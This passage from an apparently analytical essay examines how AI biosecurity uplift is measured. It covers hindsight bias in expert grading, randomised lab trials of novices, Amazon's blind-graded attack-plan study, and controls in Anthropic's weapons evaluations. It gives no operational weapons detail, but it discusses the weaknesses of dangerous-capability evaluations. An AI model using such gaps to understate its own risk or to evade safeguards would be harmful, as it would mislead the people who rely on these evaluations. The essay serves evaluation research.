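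But the argument about learning doesn't explain why the warning failed. Mandel warned jurors not to consider the inventor's solution, or even the fact that the inventor had found one. If jurors had only updated their beliefs sensibly, and could set the new information aside, they should have given about the same answers as people who had never seen it. They didn't, perhaps because they couldn't set it aside or because they ignored the warning.

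Researchers need to know the right answer to separate bias from learning. They could give a set of problems to real practitioners and record what share solve each one. Other people would then estimate what percentage of practitioners would find a solution that works. Some would see only the problem, some would also learn that somebody had solved it and how many had tried, and the rest would see the solution.

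Suppose 30% of practitioners solve a problem. If people who see only the problem guess 15% and people who also see the solution guess 35%, seeing the solution has made the guesses more accurate, even though comparing only the two groups would suggest a 20-point bias. If the people who see the solution guess 60%, seeing it has made the guesses less accurate. The set of problems should include some that hardly anyone solves, because seeing the solution may improve guesses about moderately hard problems and worsen guesses about very hard ones. Uplift researchers are well placed to run such a study because their control group shows what share of people actually solve each problem.

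### Warnings before the evidence

Most studies have warned people about hindsight after they read the case. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, argues that this is too late and tests a warning given before they read it. He recruited 132 people online and gave each of them one of two short cases. In one, a student played a prank with a fake gun, and his roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. In the other, a speaker at a rally used violent language, and supporters later killed two congressmen.

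Before reading the case, half the participants learned that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know happened, and were asked to read the facts as if they didn't know the outcome. On average, they put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% among those who weren't warned. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0069).

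This is promising, but Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing about the injury, so we can't tell whether the warning brought people's estimates closer to the foresight level or pushed them below it. The warning also told people that their estimates would probably be too high, so some may have lowered the number without thinking any differently about the case. Nobody received the same warning after the evidence, so the study can't show that the timing made the difference.

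Some later warnings have worked. Conklin describes an experiment on auditors in which a mild explanation of hindsight bias had no effect, but a stronger one, which called it unfair to use the outcome, reduced the bias. According to Zura, mock jurors in a commercial case also showed less bias after the defence lawyer told them not to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who criticise a football team's decisions once the game is over. The same approach failed in a patent case. Thinking of other outcomes does not always help either, since it made no difference to a group of practising judges.

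An evaluator could easily warn experts about hindsight bias before they open a model's answer, but there is no good evidence yet that such warnings reduce the bias in technical judgments.

### Court decisions after KSR

Real decisions suggest that legal rules about hindsight matter more than Mandel's experiments might imply. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, compared decisions before and after *KSR*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the Federal Circuit's rule. Courts found patents obvious substantially more often afterwards, and the trial courts changed more than the Federal Circuit did.

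Lunney and Johnson report that when patent holders sued and lost between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason about 65% of the time. Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982, and by 2005 the figure had fallen below 5%. It rose to nearly 20% after *KSR*. In his 2016 study, Mandel found that both the trial courts and the Federal Circuit had since moved back towards their earlier pattern.

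Judges may respond more to a rule change than mock jurors do, because judges' decisions can be reversed on appeal. They may also have taken *KSR* as a general signal to be tougher on patents. These trends don't show whether decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the patents were obvious. Changes in the law also affect which cases people bring to court. Similarly, if a company's evaluators report less uplift after it changes its grading instructions, the company can't tell from the grades alone whether the old grades were too high or the new ones are too low.

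### From jurors to safety evaluators

A safety evaluator who reads the model's answer and then asks whether a novice needed it is in the same position as Mandel's jurors who had seen the invention. The experiments give good reason to expect that seeing the answer will make the task look easier and the evaluator feel more confident. But evaluators can't use Mandel's 52-point difference to correct a baseline, because it measures how many more jurors called an invention obvious, not how many practitioners would have come up with it.

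Lunney and Johnson's defence of hindsight is much weaker for judging AI uplift. Jurors usually know less than the skilled person whose view they have to take, so seeing the solution may correct their tendency to find everything difficult. An expert evaluator tends to underestimate difficulty because of the curse of knowledge, and seeing the solution makes this worse. Mandel cites an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%. The defence may still apply to an evaluator with no technical training who has to judge what competent practitioners could do.

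The argument about learning is weaker too, because the solution came from a model rather than a person. In the earlier example, one practitioner's success raised the estimate for other practitioners from 50% to 68%. Suppose instead that a model solves 95% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones. Its success is weak evidence of which kind of problem this is, so the estimate for practitioners should rise only to about 51%. The content of the answer may still be informative, for example if it shows that a task that sounded difficult takes only one routine step, although an answer that is easy to follow may have been hard to find.

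Mandel's proposal to ask about any solution before asking about a particular one suits uplift evaluations well. The baseline includes every route by which a person might succeed without the model, but the model's answer usually shows only one. If there are three routes, and a novice has an independent 10% chance of succeeding by each, the chance of succeeding by at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An evaluator who asks only whether the novice would have found the model's route will put the baseline at 10% and overestimate the uplift. Reading the answer first can therefore make the baseline look too low or too high.

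## Randomised trials of uplift

A randomised trial replaces an expert's guess about the baseline with a count of how many people in the control group succeed without being shown the solution. An expert who thinks anyone could have succeeded with a search engine can check that belief against the count.

Hindsight can still affect a trial, because the people who design it know how to do the task. They choose the task, decide what to give participants, set the standard for success, and classify and explain the results. Any of these decisions can make the model look more or less useful, however carefully the researchers assign participants to groups.

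### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Active Site, ran the largest published trial of uplift in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

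Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet, and the researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on their devices. Both groups could read online forums but not post questions.

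The researchers took precautions against influencing the result. They registered the main outcome before the participants started work. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them, so that the staff who tested them didn't know which group had produced which. The researchers also finished their analysis plan and code before learning who had used the models.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The table also gives the success rates the researchers had assumed for people without models when deciding how many participants to recruit.

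| Task | Assumed without models | Actual without models | Actual with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 53.0% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring liquids accurately | Not given | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Measuring RNA | Not given | 6.6% | 10.4% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, and the differences between the assumed and actual baselines were much larger. The researchers were nearly right about growing cells, but they expected more than three times as many people to assemble the DNA as actually did. Without a control group, someone might have compared the 5.2% success rate of people using models with the assumed baseline of 18.8% and concluded that the models had cut success by more than two-thirds.

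One of the trial's authors says in an article published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that the measured baseline was among the trial's most useful results, because people had disagreed so much about what novices could do.

### What the null result leaves open

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. As a difference in success rates, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

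Whether this is reassuring depends on the threshold at which a company adds safeguards. There is fairly good evidence that these models gave less than ten points of uplift on these tasks, but not enough to tell whether they doubled the success rate.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling in success because so few people succeeded. The researchers calculated that they had a 36% chance of getting a significant result if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if the models tripled them. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from the same 6.6% baseline to 13.2%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without, the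 ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

People often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, argue that a negative claim needs a test of its own. The evaluator names a rate that would be worrying, then asks whether the results are good enough evidence that the true rate is lower. If nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p only if:

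(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts without a success, and ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied tests of this kind to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

By the same reasoning, four successes among 77 people give 95% confidence that the true success rate with models was below about 11.5%. This bound applies to novices with mid-2025 models, eight weeks and an equipped laboratory. It does not measure uplift, which also depends on the success rate without models.

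The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers added the analysis after the fact because too few people had finished the tasks.

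Real attackers might get more out of a model than the participants did. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model, and people might learn to use AI better with more time. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

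### Success criteria and partial progress

A trial can miss uplift if its pass mark is so strict that nobody passes or so lenient that everyone does. Researchers usually discover this problem only when they see the results, and they may then want to change the pass mark.

Hong and colleagues made several changes. After the trial, for example, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants only small amounts of DNA to work with. They matched the new mark to what their own staff could achieve. Since they still didn't know who had used the models, they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour one group. This blinding prevents hindsight about who succeeded, but researchers can still be influenced by knowing how hard the task turned out to be.

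The results also depend on which participants the analysis includes. The main analysis included everyone, and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. The researchers had also planned a second analysis of the 128 who attended regularly. In that analysis, 79.7% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of people without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Someone could argue for uplift by quoting only that figure, or against it by quoting only the DNA task. The paper reports both, but people who read only a summary see just the results its writer chose.

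The strongest evidence that the models helped comes from partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more people completed the step with models than without. However, the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A few extra people who get far can therefore put their group ahead at every step. Four of the 22 steps are only participants' own reports that they had started.

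The 22 steps don't include the measure of partial progress on the virus task that the researchers had registered in advance, which ten people in each group reached. The researchers used a lower mark instead, at which the group with models was ahead. They may have had a good reason, since a lower mark captures more of the people who made some progress. On the registered partial measures, the group with models did better on three of the four tasks, but no difference was significant. So it seems likely that the models helped people get started and get further, though the evidence is weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests.

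### Bad advice or lack of practice

Hindsight can also shape how people explain a result. In this case, the popular explanation for the lack of a large gain was tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but it can't give anyone hands-on practice. If the gain had been large, people could just as easily have explained it by pointing out that the models already outscored most virologists on written tests.

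The coding of the DNA task seemed to support this explanation. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of DNA fragments, which requires only a computer, and then assemble them in the laboratory. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if nearly everyone had known what to do but most could not carry it out in the laboratory.

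*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method of joining them. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

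| Group with models | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a choice that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |
| Failed despite a workable choice | 44 | 17 |

Under the original coding, lack of practical skill could explain 44 of the 48 failures. Under the new coding, it can explain only 17, unless some of the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues also noticed this and reported that people with models requested materials sooner but got them right about as often as people without.

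If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models could remove it. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of people without models. The uplift would have been about 14 percentage points instead of slightly below zero. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory.

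Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect that new trials could show more uplift. Better advice alone doesn't prove that uplift would be greater, because people still have to follow the advice.

The reanalysis has its own problems with hindsight. It wasn't part of the trial's plan, and the analysts knew the right combination when they read the notebooks. They also classified people by their last attempt, which was bound to be correct for the 12 who succeeded. Someone else might have chosen the right fragments at first, failed through lack of laboratory practice, blamed the choice and switched to the wrong fragments. The analysts would have counted that person as having chosen badly.

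The new counts also cover only the group with models. Fourteen people without models finished the DNA task. If the rest of that group chose wrong fragments just as often, the models' advice may have been useless but no worse than an internet search. Someone who doesn't know who succeeded could settle this by classifying every attempt in both groups.

SecureBio had also taken a side already. Nine days earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate the difficulty of laboratory work by treating very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented problems. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without models learned a practical skill, growing cells, to the required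 standard. But even after the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so practical difficulties remain.

Researchers can guard against convenient explanations by writing down beforehand what each one predicts. If practical skill is the obstacle, most people should choose the right fragments and fail afterwards, whereas if advice is the obstacle, most should choose the wrong fragments. A trial that recorded the fragments used in every attempt could have tested this from the start.

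Researchers' memory of what they expected can shift. The trial's paper describes success at growing cells as "much higher at baseline than anticipated", but the planning figure was 53% and the actual rate was 55%. The researchers may have had other predictions in mind, but they published the planning figure, so readers can see the discrepancy.

### Giving novices the key paper

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory and found much more uplift. Across eight sets of biology tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

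The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which people without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the system behind the task. They acknowledge that this "likely compresses the potential uplift window", because participants had to interpret a paper but did not have to find one.

Giving the control group the right paper raises the baseline and hides any help the model gives with searching. Only someone who already knows the solution can tell which of many thousands of papers is the right one, much as a lawyer picks out prior art with the patent in hand.

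Giving participants the paper is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a model helps beyond searching, but not if the aim is to measure how much it helps a novice who starts with nothing. Researchers could measure both by using four groups. Suppose novices score 20% with neither the paper nor the model, 55% with the paper alone, 50% with the model alone and 58% with both. The model adds 30 percentage points for people without the paper but only three for those with it, and researchers who gave everyone the paper would measure only the three-point gain.

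Every trial gives away something of this kind. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals without instructions and included irrelevant items in the list of available materials. But they divided the work into separate tasks, so both groups knew roughly what the stages were, and they provided a bank of fragments that contained the right ones. People who had to plan the whole project themselves might have needed the models more, or might have given up before the models could help.

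The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models raised the average score on one coding task from 0.167 to 0.778, but on another, everyone in both groups scored zero. The overall uplift therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. Researchers who choose tasks on which models are known to do well will tend to find more uplift. They can avoid this by choosing the tasks before they see how the model performs.

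Interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that there are usually many ways to do something harmful, and that a trial can test only a few. One warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Researchers are likely to test a route that experts already understand well, since otherwise they couldn't tell who had succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is also less tidy than that of a standard randomised trial. They randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, but the ten without such backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. This has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but people who learn virology from a model still know it when they later work without one, so the measured baseline may be too high. Some participants also found the questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers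 stopped collecting data on one of those tests early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The headline results fit this, but the reanalysis found that many people in the laboratory trial failed at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, using AI models from the same period. The difference may therefore have as much to do with the questions and the users as with the laboratory. The participants who did the coding tasks all knew how to program, and a test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask.

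Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with models scored 0.253. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some presumably replaced right answers with wrong ones. A trial with better-trained users might have found still more uplift.

### Control participants who already use AI

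A control group gives the right baseline only if its members work without the model. People in an AI trial's control group may have the model on their phones, whereas people in a drug trial's control group, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, probably can't get the drug.

Uplift looks smaller than it is when people in the control group secretly use a model. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 25% with one, but a fifth of the control group cheats. The control group's success rate will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%, so the measured uplift will be 12 percentage points instead of 15. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

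The model can also affect the control group indirectly, if participants from the two groups talk to each other. The interviewees suggested keeping the groups apart, supplying locked-down laptops, monitoring use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Some of these measures make the trial less realistic, as does removing the temptation to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for right answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

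Blocking AI completely creates a different problem, because many people now use chatbots for everyday work, and someone who suddenly loses theirs isn't the same as someone who never had one. They may have forgotten how to search efficiently, which would make the baseline too low, or they may already have learned a good deal of biology from a chatbot, which would make it too high. Hong and colleagues trained all participants to use AI and then took it away from half of them. This made the two groups comparable, but the participants without AI knew what help they had lost, and some may have tried less hard as a result.

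Researchers can't blind participants in these trials, because people know whether they are using a chatbot. They can let the control group keep its usual AI tools, but then the trial measures what the new model adds to those tools. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted researchers to state exactly which technology the new model replaces and to choose a control group that suits the decision at hand. Because baselines change as AI improves, a trial that doesn't specify its baseline becomes hard to interpret within a year or two.

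The model can change during a trial. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests after an unannounced update. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the last weeks. This matches how people use AI, but it means the trial measured uplift from a mixture of models rather than any particular one.

### Trials that keep up with new models

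Trials are slow compared with release schedules. According to METR, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are accurate. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. This works only if the company hasn't published the weights and the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

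The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such a study. Money matters less, since the trial cost less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for a leading set of biology test questions. Most of the costs are also fixed, so testing another model with the same participants adds little to the total. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future studies. The best laboratory evidence on novices therefore concerns models that are more than a year old.

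### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whom to test. Some favour novices because there are many of them and lack of expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological attacks. If a model removed that barrier, far more people would be capable of an attack. Novices are also easier to recruit, and company thresholds often refer to them.

The case for testing experts is that they start much closer to success. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas Hong and colleagues think many of their participants couldn't. If models become dangerous gradually, experts may be the first people they help to do serious harm, and a trial of novices would not detect the danger until later. Some evidence supports this view. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, 50 biologists with PhDs gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy from GPT-4, while 50 students gained 0.25. However,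 neither gain was statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the uplift in that trial as mild at most. Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview found a significant gain among biologists with PhDs, but only in the quality of written protocols.

The disagreement is partly about how many people in each group would attempt an attack, which no trial can measure. Suppose 100 novices would try and a model raises each one's chance of success by half a percentage point. That adds 0.5 successful attacks on average. If only two experts would try, but the model raises each one's chance by 30 points, it adds 0.6. Small changes in these guesses would change which group adds more attacks, so neither is safe to ignore.

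"Novice" also covers a wide range of people. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a population mean of 100, and higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The general public's baseline success rate is probably lower. The researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped, but they could check this only for the cell task, and nobody in the trial had much experience. A more informative trial would give the same tasks to novices and competent practitioners, each with their own control group.

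Trials of experts are much harder to run. METR notes that experts are hard to recruit, that potentially dangerous research needs closer oversight, and that it is hard to decide what counts as success. The last problem makes hindsight especially hard to avoid. A machine can measure whether a novice's attempt at an established technique worked, but when a team of experts tries to design something new, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and building the design to test it may be too dangerous. Other experts then have to read the design and judge whether it would work, so the trial still allows a measured comparison with a control group, but the outcome it measures is again expert opinion.

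## Expert grades and expert forecasts

When a task is too dangerous to carry out, participants write a plan and experts grade it. Experts can grade the quality of the plan itself. If some participants write their plans without the model, and the experts don't know which plans those are, the difference between the two groups' grades estimates uplift. An expert who instead grades the model's contribution has to imagine what people would have done without it, usually after reading what somebody produced with its help. Companies use both methods, sometimes for the same model.

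### Amazon's blind grading

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues used blind grading on a large scale. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams". Each team was apparently one person, usually with a little training in a relevant science. Each received a scenario that specified the weapon, the target, the budget and an imaginary attacker's life story, and then planned the rest of the attack.

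In each of the four weapon categories, one group planned for six hours with only a search engine, and another planned with the model. A third group planned with a search engine on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising the plan with the model. Before grading, staff removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. The 67 experts included scientists and specialists in terrorism and security. At least two from each panel graded every plan, and more experts graded it when the grades were far apart.

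The researchers counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, which is about one point on an eleven-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. The same grade also had to pass in both comparisons, one between people who started from scratch with and without the model, and the other between plans before and after revision. Only the radiological category met these requirements.

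| Category | Material gain over a search engine | Model-assisted work rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Cut-off for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The experts gave almost the same share of expert-level ratings in the chemical and radiological categories, but the model materially improved only the radiological plans. An expert-level rating describes the quality of the model's instruction, which Amazon didn't compare with a control group, so the rating alone doesn't establish uplift. Gupta and colleagues call expert-level instruction "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". People in the chemical category may have found equally good instruction with a search engine, or they may have failed to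 turn good instruction into a better plan.

Some of the cut-offs are judgment calls. After discussion with experts, the researchers decided that a category would pass on instruction quality if at least 10% of the work reached expert level, so all four categories passed. With a cut-off of 20%, biology would have failed. Amazon counted uplift only if a category met every criterion, so with a cut-off of 70% it would not have counted uplift in the radiological category either.

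The cut-offs in the last column come from the historical record. Attackers delivered a weapon in 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones, so the cut-off is lowest where past attackers failed most often. Historical cut-offs are better than arbitrary ones, and a plan that beats the historical rate is a reason to worry. But the criterion applies only to plans that had the model's help, and people with a search engine might have beaten the historical rate too.

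When success is unlikely, the ten-point minimum can exclude even a large relative increase. In biology, the technical experts gave plans written with the model a 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if they had given every plan in the control group 0%, the gain would have been seven points, too small to count as material. A rise from 1% to 7% would also fail the test, though it would multiply the chance of success by seven. The rule therefore excluded a positive finding on the grade closest to actual harm, although biology could have passed on other grades, such as accuracy, which had more room to rise.

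The test would also often miss a model near the ten-point threshold. If the model's true gain were exactly ten points, the measured gain would fall below ten about half the time by chance, and when it didn't, the grade would still have to pass the revision comparison. Amazon's result is good evidence that the model helped with radiological plans, but much weaker evidence that it didn't help with the others.

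### The missing revision group

The revision comparison mixes the model's help with the benefit of extra time, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Suppose a plan earns 40 points out of 100 after the first day, and four more hours of work would raise it to 48 with a search engine or 55 with the model. Amazon would measure a gain of 15 points, well above its minimum, although the model added only seven.

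This flaw can't have produced the radiological finding by itself, because that category also had to pass the comparison between people who started from scratch, where extra time played no part. It matters more for the chemical plans, which improved on security and logistics when people revised them with the model, but showed no such material gain when people started from scratch with it. The model may be better at improving a plan than at creating one, or people may have noticed their own mistakes on the second day. A comparison with a group that revised using a search engine would have shown which explanation was right.

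Measuring both kinds of help was still worthwhile. In at least one category, Gupta and colleagues found that the model made plans significantly better in one comparison and significantly worse in the other, which a single average would have hidden.

### What blind graders still have to guess

Blind grading protects a comparison from many of the graders' mistakes. Suppose plans from the control group have a 20% chance of success and plans from the group with the model have a 30% chance. An expert who knows how to do the task overrates every plan by 15 points. The grades are then 35% and 45%, and the difference is still 10 points. The ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.3, which is another reason to prefer differences to ratios when experts supply the numbers.

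The protection fails if the mistake affects one group more than the other. To be fair to people with limited time, Amazon told its technical experts not to penalise a brief plan if they were fairly sure the writer could have added the missing detail with more time. But this requires an expert to guess what a beginner knows and hasn't written down, which is the kind of judgement the curse of knowledge distorts most. If people with a chatbot submit full paragraphs and people with a search engine submit bullet points, this leniency will mostly raise the control group's grades and hide some of the uplift.

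The experts' probabilities also varied with their background. Both panels estimated the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties. The scientists averaged 2.6%, while the specialists in terrorism and security averaged 19.6% for the same plans. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below their 4% cut-off, but the average of the two panels would have been far above it. Grades like these can show that one set of plans is better than another, but readers shouldn't treat them as the odds that an attack would work.

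Amazon left out people with more training, which makes sense because its threshold concerns non-experts. One of its reasons was that their existing skill would inflate the measured effect, but this is wrong because a control group with the same training would cancel out that skill.

Before release, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data aimed at the kind of help the model had given and updating its content filters. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs.

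### Which system-card trials had controls

Anthropic publishes more graded exercises than other developers, but only some of them include people without the model.

| Exercise | People with the model | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, weapon acquisition plans, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | A control group with the internet |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol, April 2026 | 12 | Six people with the internet |
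| Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenarios, April 2026 | 10 | Graders' judgment of the finished plans |
| Claude Mythos Preview, red teaming, April 2026 | More than a dozen experts | Each expert's own estimate |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, defensive planning, September 2026 | Five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Participants' opinions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, two research scenarios, November 2026 | 16 in each scenario | Graders' and participants' estimates |

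According to the Future of Life Institute, participants in the 2025 trial had up to two days to write a plan, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues give uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had eight to ten people, so a couple of unusually good plans could account for much of the gap between the two models.

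The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview is the best controlled of the 2026 exercises. Its rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. People with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The group with the new model also did significantly better than the control group, but even its best plan contained two critical failures.

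Anthropic judged whether this result was worrying only by how people with the model did, and would have considered it notable if they had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. If they had averaged two failures and the control group 15, the result would not have counted as notable, despite the very large uplift. It would have counted if both groups had averaged one failure, even though that would have shown no uplift.

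The same trial shows how unreliable comparisons between models can be when the conditions change. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. The extra day may have helped, or the difference may be chance, since each group had ten people. A chart showing only model names and scores would leave out both the time allowed and the group sizes.

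For the catastrophic scenarios, all ten participants had the model. Anthropic would have been concerned if graders had judged even one plan both "substantially uplifted by the model" and credible enough to carry out. The graders found no such plan. They could check a plan for errors, but they had no plans from people without the model to compare it with, so to judge uplift they had to guess what those people would have written.

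### Grading an insight after reading it

Red teaming uses experts' guesses about how much a model would help as its grades. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, a 3 means that the model is as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means that it provides "rare, crucial insights" that few experts could. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of help with existing weapons. For novel weapons, it looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

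Hindsight bias is a particular problem at the top of this scale. To give a 4, an expert has to read an idea, usually with an explanation of why it works, and then judge that few of their colleagues would have thought of it. People tend to find an outcome more predictable once they have a coherent explanation for it, so an expert may give a 2 or a 3 to an insight that deserved a 4. This matters most for the novel weapons rule, which depends entirely on the 4s. Experts could write down their own best approach before seeing the model's, which would at least show whether the idea had occurred to them.

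Hindsight probably does not explain all the low grades. Experts also reported plain failures, such as needlessly complicated designs and speculation that the model presented as confidently as established facts.

Experts often disagree. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the lowest grade. They graded different scenarios, so they may all have been right, but three graders are too few to show whether the grades differed because of the scenarios or the people grading them. MCNAIR agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted Anthropic to use more experts and let outsiders check the finding.

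### "Impossible without the model"

The Mythos 5.1 exercise tested whether biologists without the relevant speciality could match specialists when both had the model. Five teams, two of which included specialists in plant disease, spent 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop against an engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

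Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap. That may be true, but nobody measured the gap without the model. If generalists with a search engine would also have come close to the specialists, the gap the model closed was small to begin with. The comparison was also very small, with two teams against three.

Seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from the next exercise that 27 of 32 people across two scenarios considered the work impossible within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. These people had tried the task only with the model. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants' opinions about how much a model helped, or would have helped, moved in opposite directions depending on their group, so such opinions are a poor substitute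 for a control group.

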